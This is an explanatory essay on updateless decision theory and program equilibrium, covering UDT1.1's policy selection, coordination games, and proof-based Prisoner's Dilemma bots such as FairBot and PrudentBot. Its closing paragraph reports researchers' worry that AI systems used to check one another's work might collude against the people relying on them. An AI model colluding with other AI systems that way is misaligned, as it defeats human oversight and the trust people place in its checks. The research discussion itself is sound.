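UDT1 chooses its output for one input at a time. This is enough for two copies with the same input, but copies with different inputs require two choices, and sometimes their outputs need to differ. When Dai posted UDT1, he assumed that choosing the best output for each input separately would produce the best policy, a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. Dai published a counterexample and a revised theory, UDT1.1, on 18 February 2010, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory*.

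### Two numbered copies

Omega tells you that it has just copied you and given the copies different numbers, 1 and 2. Yours is 1. Each copy has to choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Both copies run the algorithm S, one on the input "1" and the other on the input "2". To evaluate the letter A, copy 1 has to estimate what S would return on "2" if S returned A on "1", and Dai tried both possible answers.

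Suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = A. By symmetry, S(1) = B then implies S(2) = B. Copy 1 expects to get nothing whichever letter it chooses, so it has no reason to prefer either. If S breaks ties alphabetically, both copies choose A and get nothing.

Now suppose that S(1) = A implies S(2) = B. By symmetry, S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, so either letter seems to bring $10. Copy 1 breaks the tie by choosing A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so again both get nothing.

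Copies that expect to match do match, and they lose the money. Copies that expect to differ also match, which makes their expectation false.

Some readers found the problem easy, because a person could adopt the rule that the lower number takes the earlier letter, and an ordinary expected utility maximizer with a suitable tie-breaking rule would also get the $10. Dai agreed that the right choice was easy to find, but he wanted to know whether an algorithm designed for every decision problem could find it by considering logical correlation alone.

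### Choosing for every input at once

UDT1.1 begins by setting its input aside. It lists every policy it could carry out, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. Only then does it look up the output for the input it received. The numbered copies have four policies to compare:

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
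| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies are equally good. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, for instance by taking whichever policy comes first in the table. Both therefore choose the same policy, which tells copy 1 to return A and copy 2 to return B. UDT1 failed because the shared tie-break was between letters rather than policies, so both copies chose the same letter.

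McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes both versions in terms of the mathematical intuition M, a possible run E of all the world programs, and the utility U(E) of that run. In UDT1, the expected utility of returning Y on input X is

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

In UDT1.1, M takes a whole policy f in place of the input and the output:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The algorithm finds the policy f* with the highest expected utility and returns f*(X). Since X appears only in this last step, both copies do the same calculation until then. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

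Numbering the players would also help in Hofstadter's game, where one of twenty players wins a billion dollars by being the only one to send a telegram. When each rolled a die, a player's chance of winning was just under 2 percent. If the players were copies numbered from 1 to 20, they could all follow the policy "send a telegram only if your number is 1". One of them would always win, and each would have a 5 percent chance of being that one.

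### A Prisoner's Dilemma with random roles

The same method applies to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two machines run S, and a fair coin decides which is number 1 and which is number 2. Each machine learns its number, then both choose at the same time. S maximizes the payoff of the machine that was built first. That machine is equally likely to have either number, so S scores each policy by the average of the two players' payoffs.

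The third column below uses the standard payoffs. The fourth raises the payoff of a lone defector from 6 to 12.

| Move on "1" | Move on "2" | Average, standard payoffs | Average, lone defector gets 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 |

With the standard payoffs, UDT1.1 makes both machines cooperate. It barely needs logical correlation to do so, because cooperating on one number raises the average by 2 whatever S returns on the other. UDT1 would also cooperate, unless it was certain that the other machine would do the opposite of what it did, in which case it would be indifferent.

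If a lone defector gets 12, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the best policy now is for one number to cooperate and the other to defect, which averages 6. This happens whenever a lone defector gets more than 10. (Many definitions of the repeated game exclude such payoffs, because players could otherwise do better by taking turns to defect than by always cooperating.)

UDT1 has the same trouble here as with the letters. If each machine assumes that the other will match it, it compares 5 with 1, and both cooperate. If each expects the other to cooperate regardless, it compares 5 with 6, so both defect and get 1. If they ignored their numbers and randomized, they would average at most about 5.17, still less than 6, by each cooperating with a probability of five sixths.

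"Choose as your copy does" and "choose the best policy" are therefore different rules. Someone who follows the first compares only the policies that give every copy the same move. The usual examples don't show the difference, because both rules lead to the same moves when the copies receive the same input and cannot randomize, and also in the numbered game with the standard payoffs.

The second rule also requires a machine to cooperate alone when it knows that this will get it nothing and that defecting would get it 1. If the machine updated on its number and cared only about its own payoff from then on, it would defect. It has a reason to comply only if it still counts the case in which the coin gave it the other number, just as an agent pays Omega in counterfactual mugging only if it still counts the other result of the toss.

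### Whether UDT1 needed fixing

Nesov thought Dai should look for correlation in mutual prediction, in which player 1 thinks about player 2, who is thinking about player 1. This could also connect players with different source code, with exact copies as a special case. He argued that labels are arbitrary, so we shouldn't assume that the players' moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma will match because both are called "cooperate". If someone swapped the letters on copy 2's buttons, Omega's game would reward the copies for choosing the same letter, although nothing important about the game would have changed.

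Dai replied that he couldn't see how mutual prediction would solve the problem of the numbered copies, and asked for a worked example. Nesov later acknowledged that although an agent that has not yet learned its number can decide what both copies will do, it was "far from clear" how a copy that has seen one number could control a copy that has seen the other. He still expected such a solution to exist, because one could pose the same problem to two agents that had never had anything in common.

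McAllister defended UDT1 differently, pointing out that it doesn't specify the mathematical intuition. Suppose copy 1's intuition is certain that copy 2 will return B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2's intuition is certain that copy 1 will return A. Copy 1 then expects money only if it returns A, and copy 2 only if it returns B. They return those letters, so both predictions are correct and UDT1 solves the problem without considering whole policies.

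Nesov called this cheating. By choosing the intuition to suit the game, a designer could make a UDT1 agent do anything, including the worst thing possible. McAllister responded with three conditions that do not mention which choices win:

1. The intuition is certain of what will follow from each output.
2. The agent really gets the utility it expects from the output it chooses.
3. If someone interfered with one copy and changed its output, leaving the other copy alone, the result would be the one that the intuition predicted.

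McAllister worked through every case and found that only two intuitions meet all three conditions. One leads copy 1 to choose A and copy 2 to choose B, and the other does the reverse, so the copies win with either intuition.

Nesov still objected to the certainty. Nothing in the description of the game favours one solution over the other, so he did not see how any calculation could justify being sure of one. A mathematical intuition is meant to be a general algorithm that works out its own probabilities, so a designer cannot decide in advance what it will conclude about a particular game. McAllister answered that a tie-breaking rule would be enough to select one of the two intuitions, and UDT1.1 also relies on such a rule.

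McAllister's conditions have a more serious weakness. The third condition concerns what happens if one output changes while the other stays the same, which is also the test for a Nash equilibrium. This works for the letters because, without randomizing, the copies are in equilibrium only when they choose different letters. In a game that also has a bad equilibrium, the conditions allow an intuition that leads the copies to it. McAllister had expected that the third condition might need replacing for other problems.

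### Good and bad equilibria

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, describe a game of this kind. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

On each turn, UDT1 has to estimate what it does on the other turn. Suppose it assigns probability g to the other press being green, whichever button it presses now. Green is then worth 10g and red 5(1 − g), so it presses green only if g exceeds one third. An agent that expects to press red on the other turn presses red now, turns out to be right and gets $5. This outcome meets all three of McAllister's conditions, because changing either press alone would leave the agent with nothing. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and presses green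 twice. UDT1 would also press green twice if it weren't told which turn it was, because both turns would then involve the same input.

Examples like this suggest that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 can be described using a game in which each possible input is a separate player and all players have the same utility function. The best policy is always a Nash equilibrium of this game, because changing the action for a single input cannot improve it. But there may be other equilibria with lower payoffs, and UDT1 can end up in one of them. On this reading, UDT1.1 is a method for selecting the best equilibrium.

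Choosing a whole policy does more than settle ties. Suppose Omega paid the numbered copies $11 each for "A on 1, B on 2" and still paid $10 each for the reverse. The two good policies would no longer tie, but if each copy expected the other to follow the $10 policy, neither would have a reason to switch alone.

A participant in a later discussion rejected the equilibrium reading and offered two games as counterexamples. In the first, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms with two buttons each. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and UDT1 finds the good one if Alice and Bob are copies with identical inputs. In the second, an experimenter tells each of them which button to press, possibly different ones. Both win $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing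 if neither does. The only equilibrium is for both to obey, but the participant argued that UDT1 cannot reach it.

The argument about the second game depends on the version of UDT1. The participant had in mind a version that acts only on what it can prove, so it would look for a proof that the payoff will be a certain amount if every instance told to press button 1 obeys. It can't find one if the other player may have received a different instruction, because the payoff also depends on what S does with that instruction. UDT1.1 considers both instructions at once, so it can prove the payoff of its policy. Dai's original version avoids this problem by using probabilities. Whatever it believes about the other player, obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100. The equilibrium reading therefore fits Dai's version well, but the proof-based version has this further reason to need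 UDT1.1.

People also disagreed about whether choosing policies matters when there is only one agent. In their paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares said they preferred a version of the theory that chooses policies, but they set it aside for simplicity because, as far as they could tell, the difference mattered only in dilemmas with several agents. A critic replied with a case with one agent and a predictor. You wake up in a red or a blue room and press one of two buttons, and the predictor predicts which button you would have pressed if the room had been the other colour. You get $100 if the predicted button differs from the one you pressed. The discussion ended with an admission that the restriction to several agents was wrong, and a weaker suggestion that choosing policies matters only when the agent's possible instances would have to coordinate before observing anything. The critic's case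 fits that suggestion, because the prediction has the same role as a second copy's choice.

### Players who want different things

The numbered copies want the same outcome, so any policy that is best for one is best for the other. Dai had hoped that agents with different source code and different preferences might reach a good and fair outcome if each pursued its own preferences and took logical correlation into account. He thought the copies' failure under UDT1 was a bad sign for this larger problem, because if correlation is too weak to coordinate two copies with the same goal, it may not be enough for agents that differ in both code and preferences.

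He later gave a small example. Two agents are identical except in their preferences, and they cannot randomize:

| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| **Row plays D** | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The two agents need to make different moves, but each wants to be the one who plays D. UDT1.1 does not specify whose utility function to use when ranking the policies. If each agent uses its own, Row prefers the policy in which Row plays D and Column plays C, so it plays D. Column prefers the reverse, so it also plays D, and both get nothing. Dai could see no principled way for them to decide who should settle for 4. He thought they would have to rely on some accidental detail of how they were built, if they could decide at all. He asked whether anyone could describe reasoning that solved both this game and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

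Dai suggested working from the top down instead, by first specifying a fair way to merge the agents' preferences and then finding a way to get them to join. The merged preferences would form a single utility function, so UDT1.1 could choose the policy. But the difficulty then lies in the merger. If the merged function adds up the payoffs, mutual cooperation has the highest total with the standard payoffs. If a lone defector gets 12, however, the total is highest when one player defects and the other cooperates and gets nothing. Copies can accept this before a coin assigns their roles, but a player who already knows that she would be the cooperator gets more by staying out, even if everyone then defects.

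UDT1 fails because it evaluates one output at a time, so its failure does not prove that correlation is too weak in general. But the fix in UDT1.1 relies on the copies' shared goal and shared code, which agents of different origins lack.

### The cost of planning for every input

Even a single agent would struggle to carry out UDT1.1, because the number of policies grows extremely fast. Suppose an agent makes ten choices between two actions, and before each choice after the first it observes a 0 or a 1. It could face 1,023 different histories, so it has 2^1023 policies to compare, a number with 308 digits. No shortcut works for every problem, since an environment could reward one policy and punish all others.

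For this reason, Demski and colleagues prefer to work with the older theory, UDT1, although they know its flaw. They study when an agent would have no motive to rewrite itself. They can easily show that a UDT1.1 agent has no such motive, as long as its payoff depends on its outward behaviour and not on how it thinks. But a UDT1.1 agent plans everything in one computation, so it never has to trust its later decisions, and they consider such planning unrealistic for a powerful agent. A UDT1 agent decides as situations arise, while still uncertain about its other choices. To prove a similar result for UDT1, they have to assume that the agent faces no coordination problems like the one with the red and green buttons. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

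In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, Diffractor (2024) tried to adapt UDT to agents with limited computing power. Diffractor planned ten parts, with the algorithm in the eighth, but the forum's page for the sequence lists only five. UDT1.01 is closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1. It aims for a policy that no small change would improve, but doesn't guarantee finding the best one, so an agent using it could still settle for the red button.

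A reader commented on the first part that he had thought UDT calculated the best policy in advance by definition. Diffractor pointed out that Dai's original post contains no such calculation, and Dai then quoted his own 2010 explanation of the flaw. So by 2024, at least some readers associated the name UDT with the corrected theory rather than the one Dai first published.

An agent that does not fix its whole policy at the start has to decide, each time it acts, how far to follow what its earlier self would have wanted. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* divides the consequences of an act into three main kinds and evaluates each with the beliefs the agent held at a different time:

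- For effects on the agent's future, it uses its current beliefs.
- For effects on its past, which arise because someone predicted the act, it uses the beliefs of the past self that the prediction affected.
- For effects in worlds that did not come about, it uses the beliefs of the last self that did not yet know which world it was in.

In counterfactual mugging, the last rule has the agent use the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin had landed, so the $10,000 still counts. The agent also corrects for mistakes that its earlier self expected its later self to make. None of these rules is absolute, because effects on the future can outweigh what the earlier self would have wanted if they turn out to be far more important than it foresaw.

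The agent also saves work by estimating only how each act changes its overall expected utility, without tracing the act's effect on every other situation. Similarly, a person may believe that keeping secrets is generally beneficial without knowing on which occasions it helps. For an agent with two actions and ten binary observations, this reduces the number of quantities to track from about two million to about two thousand, though the number still grows exponentially with the number of observations.

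An earlier self can guide a later one only if it has opinions about situations it never considered. In the fifth part of *UDT1.01*, Diffractor proposes to reconstruct these opinions when the later self needs them, giving the earlier self a little extra thinking time proportional to the question's length. Suppose Omega asks for $10 because the trillionth digit of pi is even, and would have paid $100 if it had been odd. The later self may know the digit, but the earlier one could not have worked it out in the short time allowed, so the agent pays. If the question had been whether 206,892,346 is even, the earlier self would have seen the answer immediately, and the agent would keep its $10.

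Diffractor wanted to supply these opinions with a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. In the usual version, the price of one statement can depend on the prices of all the others, so the agent cannot ask about a single statement in isolation. Diffractor got around this by arranging the statements so that each price depends on only finitely many others. Other technical obstacles kept the inductor from working properly inside UDT1.01, and Diffractor encouraged others to work on the problem.

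## Programs that read each other's source code

UDT1.1 gives copies a way to coordinate once they know they are copies, but it doesn't give an agent a way to find out whether another program's output depends on its own. If two programs can read each other's source code before they move, each can check the other's code for this dependence. The first programs written for this game only checked whether the opponent's source code was identical to their own. Later ones searched for proofs about what the opponent would do, and some of these cooperate with programs whose code is very different from their own.

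### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In the 1980s, Preston McAfee and Howard independently described a program that compares its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Moshe Tennenholtz described it again in 2004, and people now usually call it CliqueBot. The program needs its own text for the comparison, but no text can contain a complete copy of itself. Programmers get around this by quining, which lets a program rebuild its whole text from a partial copy and instructions for completing it.

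With the standard payoffs, two CliqueBots get 5 each. CliqueBot is also "unexploitable", which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines as never cooperating with an opponent that defects against it. If one designer replaces her CliqueBot with any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and she gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither designer can gain by changing only her own program. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

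A designer who follows CDT can accept all of this, because the program she submits causally affects the other program's move, as in Dai's submission game.

CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs' text and ignores their behaviour. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding a comment to one of two identical programs. The computer ignores comments when it runs a program, but the two now defect against each other. Howard wrote his program in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in the theory of computable functions. These two would also have defected against each other, as LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*. A designer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to foresee each one.

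Binmore suggested in 1987 that programs might exchange their codes before playing, though he still thought cooperation irrational. He argued that a rational player has to cope with opponents who reason differently from her, and CliqueBot cannot do that.

Another approach is to run the opponent's code and copy its move. Two programs that do this never finish, because each has to simulate the other simulating it. Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) solves this by adding a small random element. As Levine explains in *Math for AI safety* (2026), such programs have a small probability of acting without simulating anything, so the chain of simulations eventually ends. Suppose a program cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. Two such programs always cooperate, because the last one in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A program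 that always defects gets 1 + 5ε against this strategy, which is less than 5 as long as ε is below 0.8. However, it still exploits the strategy a fraction ε of the time.

### An agent that searches for proofs

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as "cousin_it", replaced UDT1's mathematical intuition with a search for proofs. He first described the idea in an email to the decision-theory-workshop mailing list, then expanded it into *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He claimed credit only for the formalization, which built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control" and on the work of Dai and Yudkowsky.

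As in UDT1, the world is a program that calls the agent, S, and returns a utility. S can read both its own code and the world program's. In the game between two copies, the world program calls S once for each player and returns Row's payoff.

S then works as follows:

1. It goes through all proofs up to some maximum length, looking for theorems of the form "if S returns A, then the world program returns U".
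2. It picks the theorem with the highest U.
3. It returns the action A named in that theorem.

In the copies' game, S can prove "if S returns *cooperate*, the world program returns 5" by replacing both of the world program's calls to S with "cooperate". It can prove in the same way that defecting returns 1, so it cooperates. Neither proof requires S to examine its own code. If Column runs a differently written program, S2, then S also needs a proof that S2 always returns the same output as S. If it finds one, it cooperates too.

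One reader asked what this adds to the simpler method of replacing every call to the agent with a fixed move and seeing which move works best. Slepnev admitted it adds little, apart from recognizing equivalent programs. His aim was to show that a deterministic agent that knows its own code completely can still compare actions.

This partly answers Schwarz's complaint that nobody knows what would be the case if a mathematical falsehood were true. S can work without a theory of this, because it only proves conditional statements. If S cooperates, then "S returns *defect*" is false, and in ordinary logic every conditional that begins with a false statement is true. "If S defects, Row gets a million" is therefore true, but S cannot prove it if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If S had such a proof, it would defect and get 1 rather than a million, so the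 system would have proved something false.

Soares and Fallenstein treat proof search and graphs like those in TDT as two ways to formalize reasoning about logically impossible actions. Slepnev thought his method explained only an agent's claims about its own possible actions. He wrote that an agent that reasoned about a different agent in this way would "fail miserably".

### Löb's theorem and spurious proofs

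The argument about the million shows that S cannot prove anything too good about an action it rejects. A proof of something too bad is more dangerous, because S will then avoid the action and the claim will never be tested. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 makes such a proof possible.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such systems can express claims about their own proofs, since proofs can be coded as numbers. According to the theorem, if PA proves "if X is provable in PA, then X is true", then PA also proves X. PA can therefore prove the quoted statement only for those X that it can prove. This is surprising because one might expect PA to prove the statement for every X, including false ones.

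The proof uses a sentence L that says, in effect, "if L is provable, then X". Gödel's methods show how to construct one. Suppose that PA proves "if X is provable, then X", and now reason within PA:

1. Suppose L is provable. PA can check the proof, so it can also prove that L is provable.
2. L says that if L is provable, then X. Together with the previous step, this gives a proof of X.
3. By assumption, if X is provable, then X is true. So X is true.
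4. PA has now shown that if L is provable, then X. That is L itself, so PA has proved L.
5. Since L is provable, X follows.

Slepnev, as Cousin it, in *AI cooperation in practice*, used a puzzle to show the effect on a program. The program searches for a proof that it will itself return 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it tries the same with 2 and then 3, and if all these searches fail it returns 0. At least one reader expected 0, since nothing seems to get the first proof started. But PA can verify from the code that if a proof of "the program returns 1" exists, the program will find it and return 1. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists. (The program needs a generous enough limit on the length of proofs.)

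A spurious proof arises in the same way. Suppose a badly designed S begins by looking for proofs of two statements, "if S cooperates, Row gets 0" and "if S defects, Row gets 1", and defects as soon as it has both. The second is easy to prove. PA can verify that if the first has a proof, S will defect, which makes "S cooperates" false and the first statement true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves the first statement. Both statements are true, but once S finds the proofs, it defects against its own copy and gets 1 instead of 5.

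This S goes wrong because it stops too early. If it had gone on to find the proof that cooperating brings 5, it would have cooperated. In more complicated worlds, however, the useful proof may be much longer than the misleading one, and the agent may run out of time before finding it.

The usual repair is called "playing chicken with the universe". Before doing anything else, S looks for a proof that it will not take some action. If it finds one, it immediately takes that action. In a sound system this search never succeeds, because success would make the proved statement false. Suppose PA could still prove that cooperating brings 0. PA can also prove that cooperating brings 5, and the two proofs would combine into a proof that S doesn't cooperate. S would find this proof in its first search and cooperate, which contradicts the proof. So PA cannot prove that cooperating brings 0. The first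 search has to allow somewhat longer proofs than the second, or S might miss the combined proof.

The repair helps an agent that relies on proofs, but UDT1 was supposed to work with probabilities. A commenter on Slepnev's post showed that the same problem can arise there too. Suppose the world program returns 1,000 if the agent takes action 1, and 5 otherwise. A probability function assigns 99 percent to "action 1 leads to 1" and 99 percent to "action 2 leads to 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5, so both conditionals are true. Checking only how often the function assigned high probabilities to falsehoods would reveal no problem. Another participant concluded that a mathematical intuition could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time".

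### Why two FairBots cooperate

The second puzzle in *AI cooperation in practice* was meant to formalize a strategy that Yudkowsky had proposed for the Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperate if and only if you expect the other player to cooperate if and only if you do. Until then, people knew how to make this work only by reasoning from symmetry. Slepnev wanted it to work for two very different programs, such as an AI built by humans and one built by aliens.

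Barasz and colleagues, among them Yudkowsky, developed this line of work at a MIRI workshop in Berkeley in April 2013. Their simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it can't be exploited.

FairBot's move against another FairBot is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Slepnev was the first to prove that they cooperate. Barasz and colleagues give a version of his proof for two separately written FairBots, so it does not depend on their being copies. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

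1. PA can verify from the two programs that if B is provable, A is true, and that if A is provable, B is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and so is B.
3. By the first step, A and B are then both true. PA has therefore proved "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

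The proof does not require the two programs to share any text. A FairBot written in BASIC cooperates with one specified as a formula, whereas Howard's and McAfee's programs would not have cooperated across such a difference. The two FairBots can also search for proofs in different formal systems if both systems include a suitable common core.

The result depends on what the programs try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Although CupodBot cooperates by default, two copies of it defect against each other if they can search through long enough proofs. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with the two moves exchanged. So two exact copies can read each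 other's code, verify that their moves will match, and still get 1 each. Unlike Slepnev's agent, neither program compares the payoffs. FairBot does well against its copy because its designer chose the right statement for it to prove.

### PrudentBot and unconditional cooperators

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 5 where it could have had 6. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to take the extra 1. PrudentBot cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

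- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. The first test makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it.

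FairBot passes the second test, but proving this requires the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but if PA were inconsistent it would also prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it can prove that FairBot defects. PrudentBot passes the test for the same reason. Once the opponent passes the second test, PrudentBot and its opponent each cooperate if they find a proof that the other does, and Löb's theorem leads to cooperation as before. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate with its own copy.

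With the standard payoffs, the program on the left gets:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **DefectBot** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **FairBot** | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **PrudentBot** | 6 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate with PrudentBot, so testing how they treat PrudentBot itself cannot tell them apart. Barasz and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to a broad class of programs that choose their moves by what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour. Any program in the class that provably cooperates with FairBot, and does not check how its opponent treats third parties, must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

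Barasz and colleagues use an example to show that a program's unconditional cooperation alone is not enough reason to cooperate in return, though some people may think doing so is a virtue. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out, which could infect her friends. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, which would give it a small chance of starting an outbreak, but it won't. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay it.

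No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, because for any program X, someone could write an opponent that cooperates with every program except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates with exactly those programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 1 against TrollBot, while CooperateBot gets 5. The researchers thought such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally, but they could not find a satisfactory definition of "optimal" that excluded them.

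The method also doesn't determine what players should do when several outcomes are acceptable. In other games, programs modelled on FairBot and PrudentBot would face a coordination or bargaining problem with each other, and the proofs don't show how to resolve it. Nesov raised this difficulty about players who want different bargains.

### Programs that must stop searching

FairBot searches through proofs of any length, so it would never return an answer against DefectBot. A real program has to stop searching at some proof length and defect if it has found no proof. Barasz and colleagues wrote that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known, and that with the right limits all their results would hold for programs that stop.

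Later work confirms this for FairBot. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, and two copies of the bounded FairBot cooperate once k is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. AI systems wrote most of the 159,000 lines of code, but the checker accepts only correct proofs. Levine lists how large k must be as an open problem, and suggests starting with two specific programs in a weak proof system and finding the smallest k at which they cooperate.

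PrudentBot is harder, because its second test requires a proof that another program's search will fail. Such a proof may be longer than any the failed search covered. Duclaux and colleagues show the problem with a program that searches for a proof, of length at most k, that it will defect against its own copy. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate, making the proved statement false. So it defects, but any proof that it does is longer than k.

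In the unbounded case, PrudentBot avoids the difficulty by using the stronger system PA+1. With a fixed limit, the only comparable step is to allow longer proofs. Whether PrudentBot can work with the same limit as its opponent depends on an open question about proof lengths, roughly whether a system can prove, within about n symbols, that it contains no contradiction of length n. The 2014 assurance that everything would carry over to bounded programs therefore remains unproved for PrudentBot, at least when the two programs have equal limits.

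Duclaux and colleagues settled the match between the bounded FairBot and CupodBot, whose outcome had been an open question since 2022. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout both programs turns each into the other, and turns every proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of k.

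They then asked which programs would spread in a population. They took eight programs, including these two as well as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and let each program's share grow whenever its payoff was above average. In every simulation, the population ended up cooperating fully, although universal defection was also an equilibrium. Sometimes only the bounded FairBot survived. More often it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, because all three get the same payoff against one another. Defectors could invade a population of only CooperateBots, but none of the eight programs could do better than the bounded FairBot in a population of bounded FairBots.

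These results depend on which programs took part. With ten programs, 97.5 percent of the populations reached full cooperation. Unlike in Dai's submission game, each program in the simulations knows which opponent it is facing.

Barasz and colleagues asked whether their theorems mean that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet." Real agents rarely get a perfectly reliable copy of each other's code, and the proofs could take impossibly long to find. But the theorems do show that programs don't have to be identical to cooperate, as long as each can prove the required facts about the other.

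### Programs that see only part of the other's code

In 2023, Oesterheld and co-authors studied games between programs whose only information about each other is how similar they are. According to Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a single number that measures its similarity to the other and uses it to set its probability of cooperating.

An example shows when this is enough. Suppose the number is noisy, and each program cooperates only if it reads "similar". Two identical programs read "similar" with probability s, and two different programs do so with probability t. If both designers submit this program, each expects a payoff of 5s + (1 − s), or 1 + 4s. A designer who submits a different program can expect at most 1 + 5t, by always defecting, so neither gains by switching as long as 4s is greater than 5t. If s is 0.9, t has to be below 0.72. CliqueBot is the case without noise,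 where s is 1 and t is 0.

But t depends on how the other designer changes her program. If she can change the final move alone, so that the program still looks almost the same, t will be close to s and she will gain by defecting. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Suppose each player could replace any program she might submit with one that looks the same to her opponent and makes any move she likes. Then the outcomes of the program equilibria in which nobody randomizes are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Fully hidden code is the extreme case, since all programs then look the same.

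The theorem doesn't settle what copies with hidden code should do, because it assumes, like any appeal to Nash equilibrium, that one player can change her program while the other's stays fixed. Readable code lets programs respond to each other, which even a follower of CDT can use. But readable code doesn't resolve the older dispute about the designers' own choices.

Duclaux and colleagues tested a case between full and hidden code, in which programs receive only a probability for each program they might be facing. A program cooperates if it is likely enough that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if it could identify it. At every level of caution they tried, better information led to more cooperation, both in the best equilibrium and in the populations that evolved, except in a few narrow ranges where the programs knew very little. They consider this result both hopeful and worrying,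 because AI systems that developers use to check one another's work might collude against the people relying on them. Limiting what these systems can learn about each other could make that less likely.
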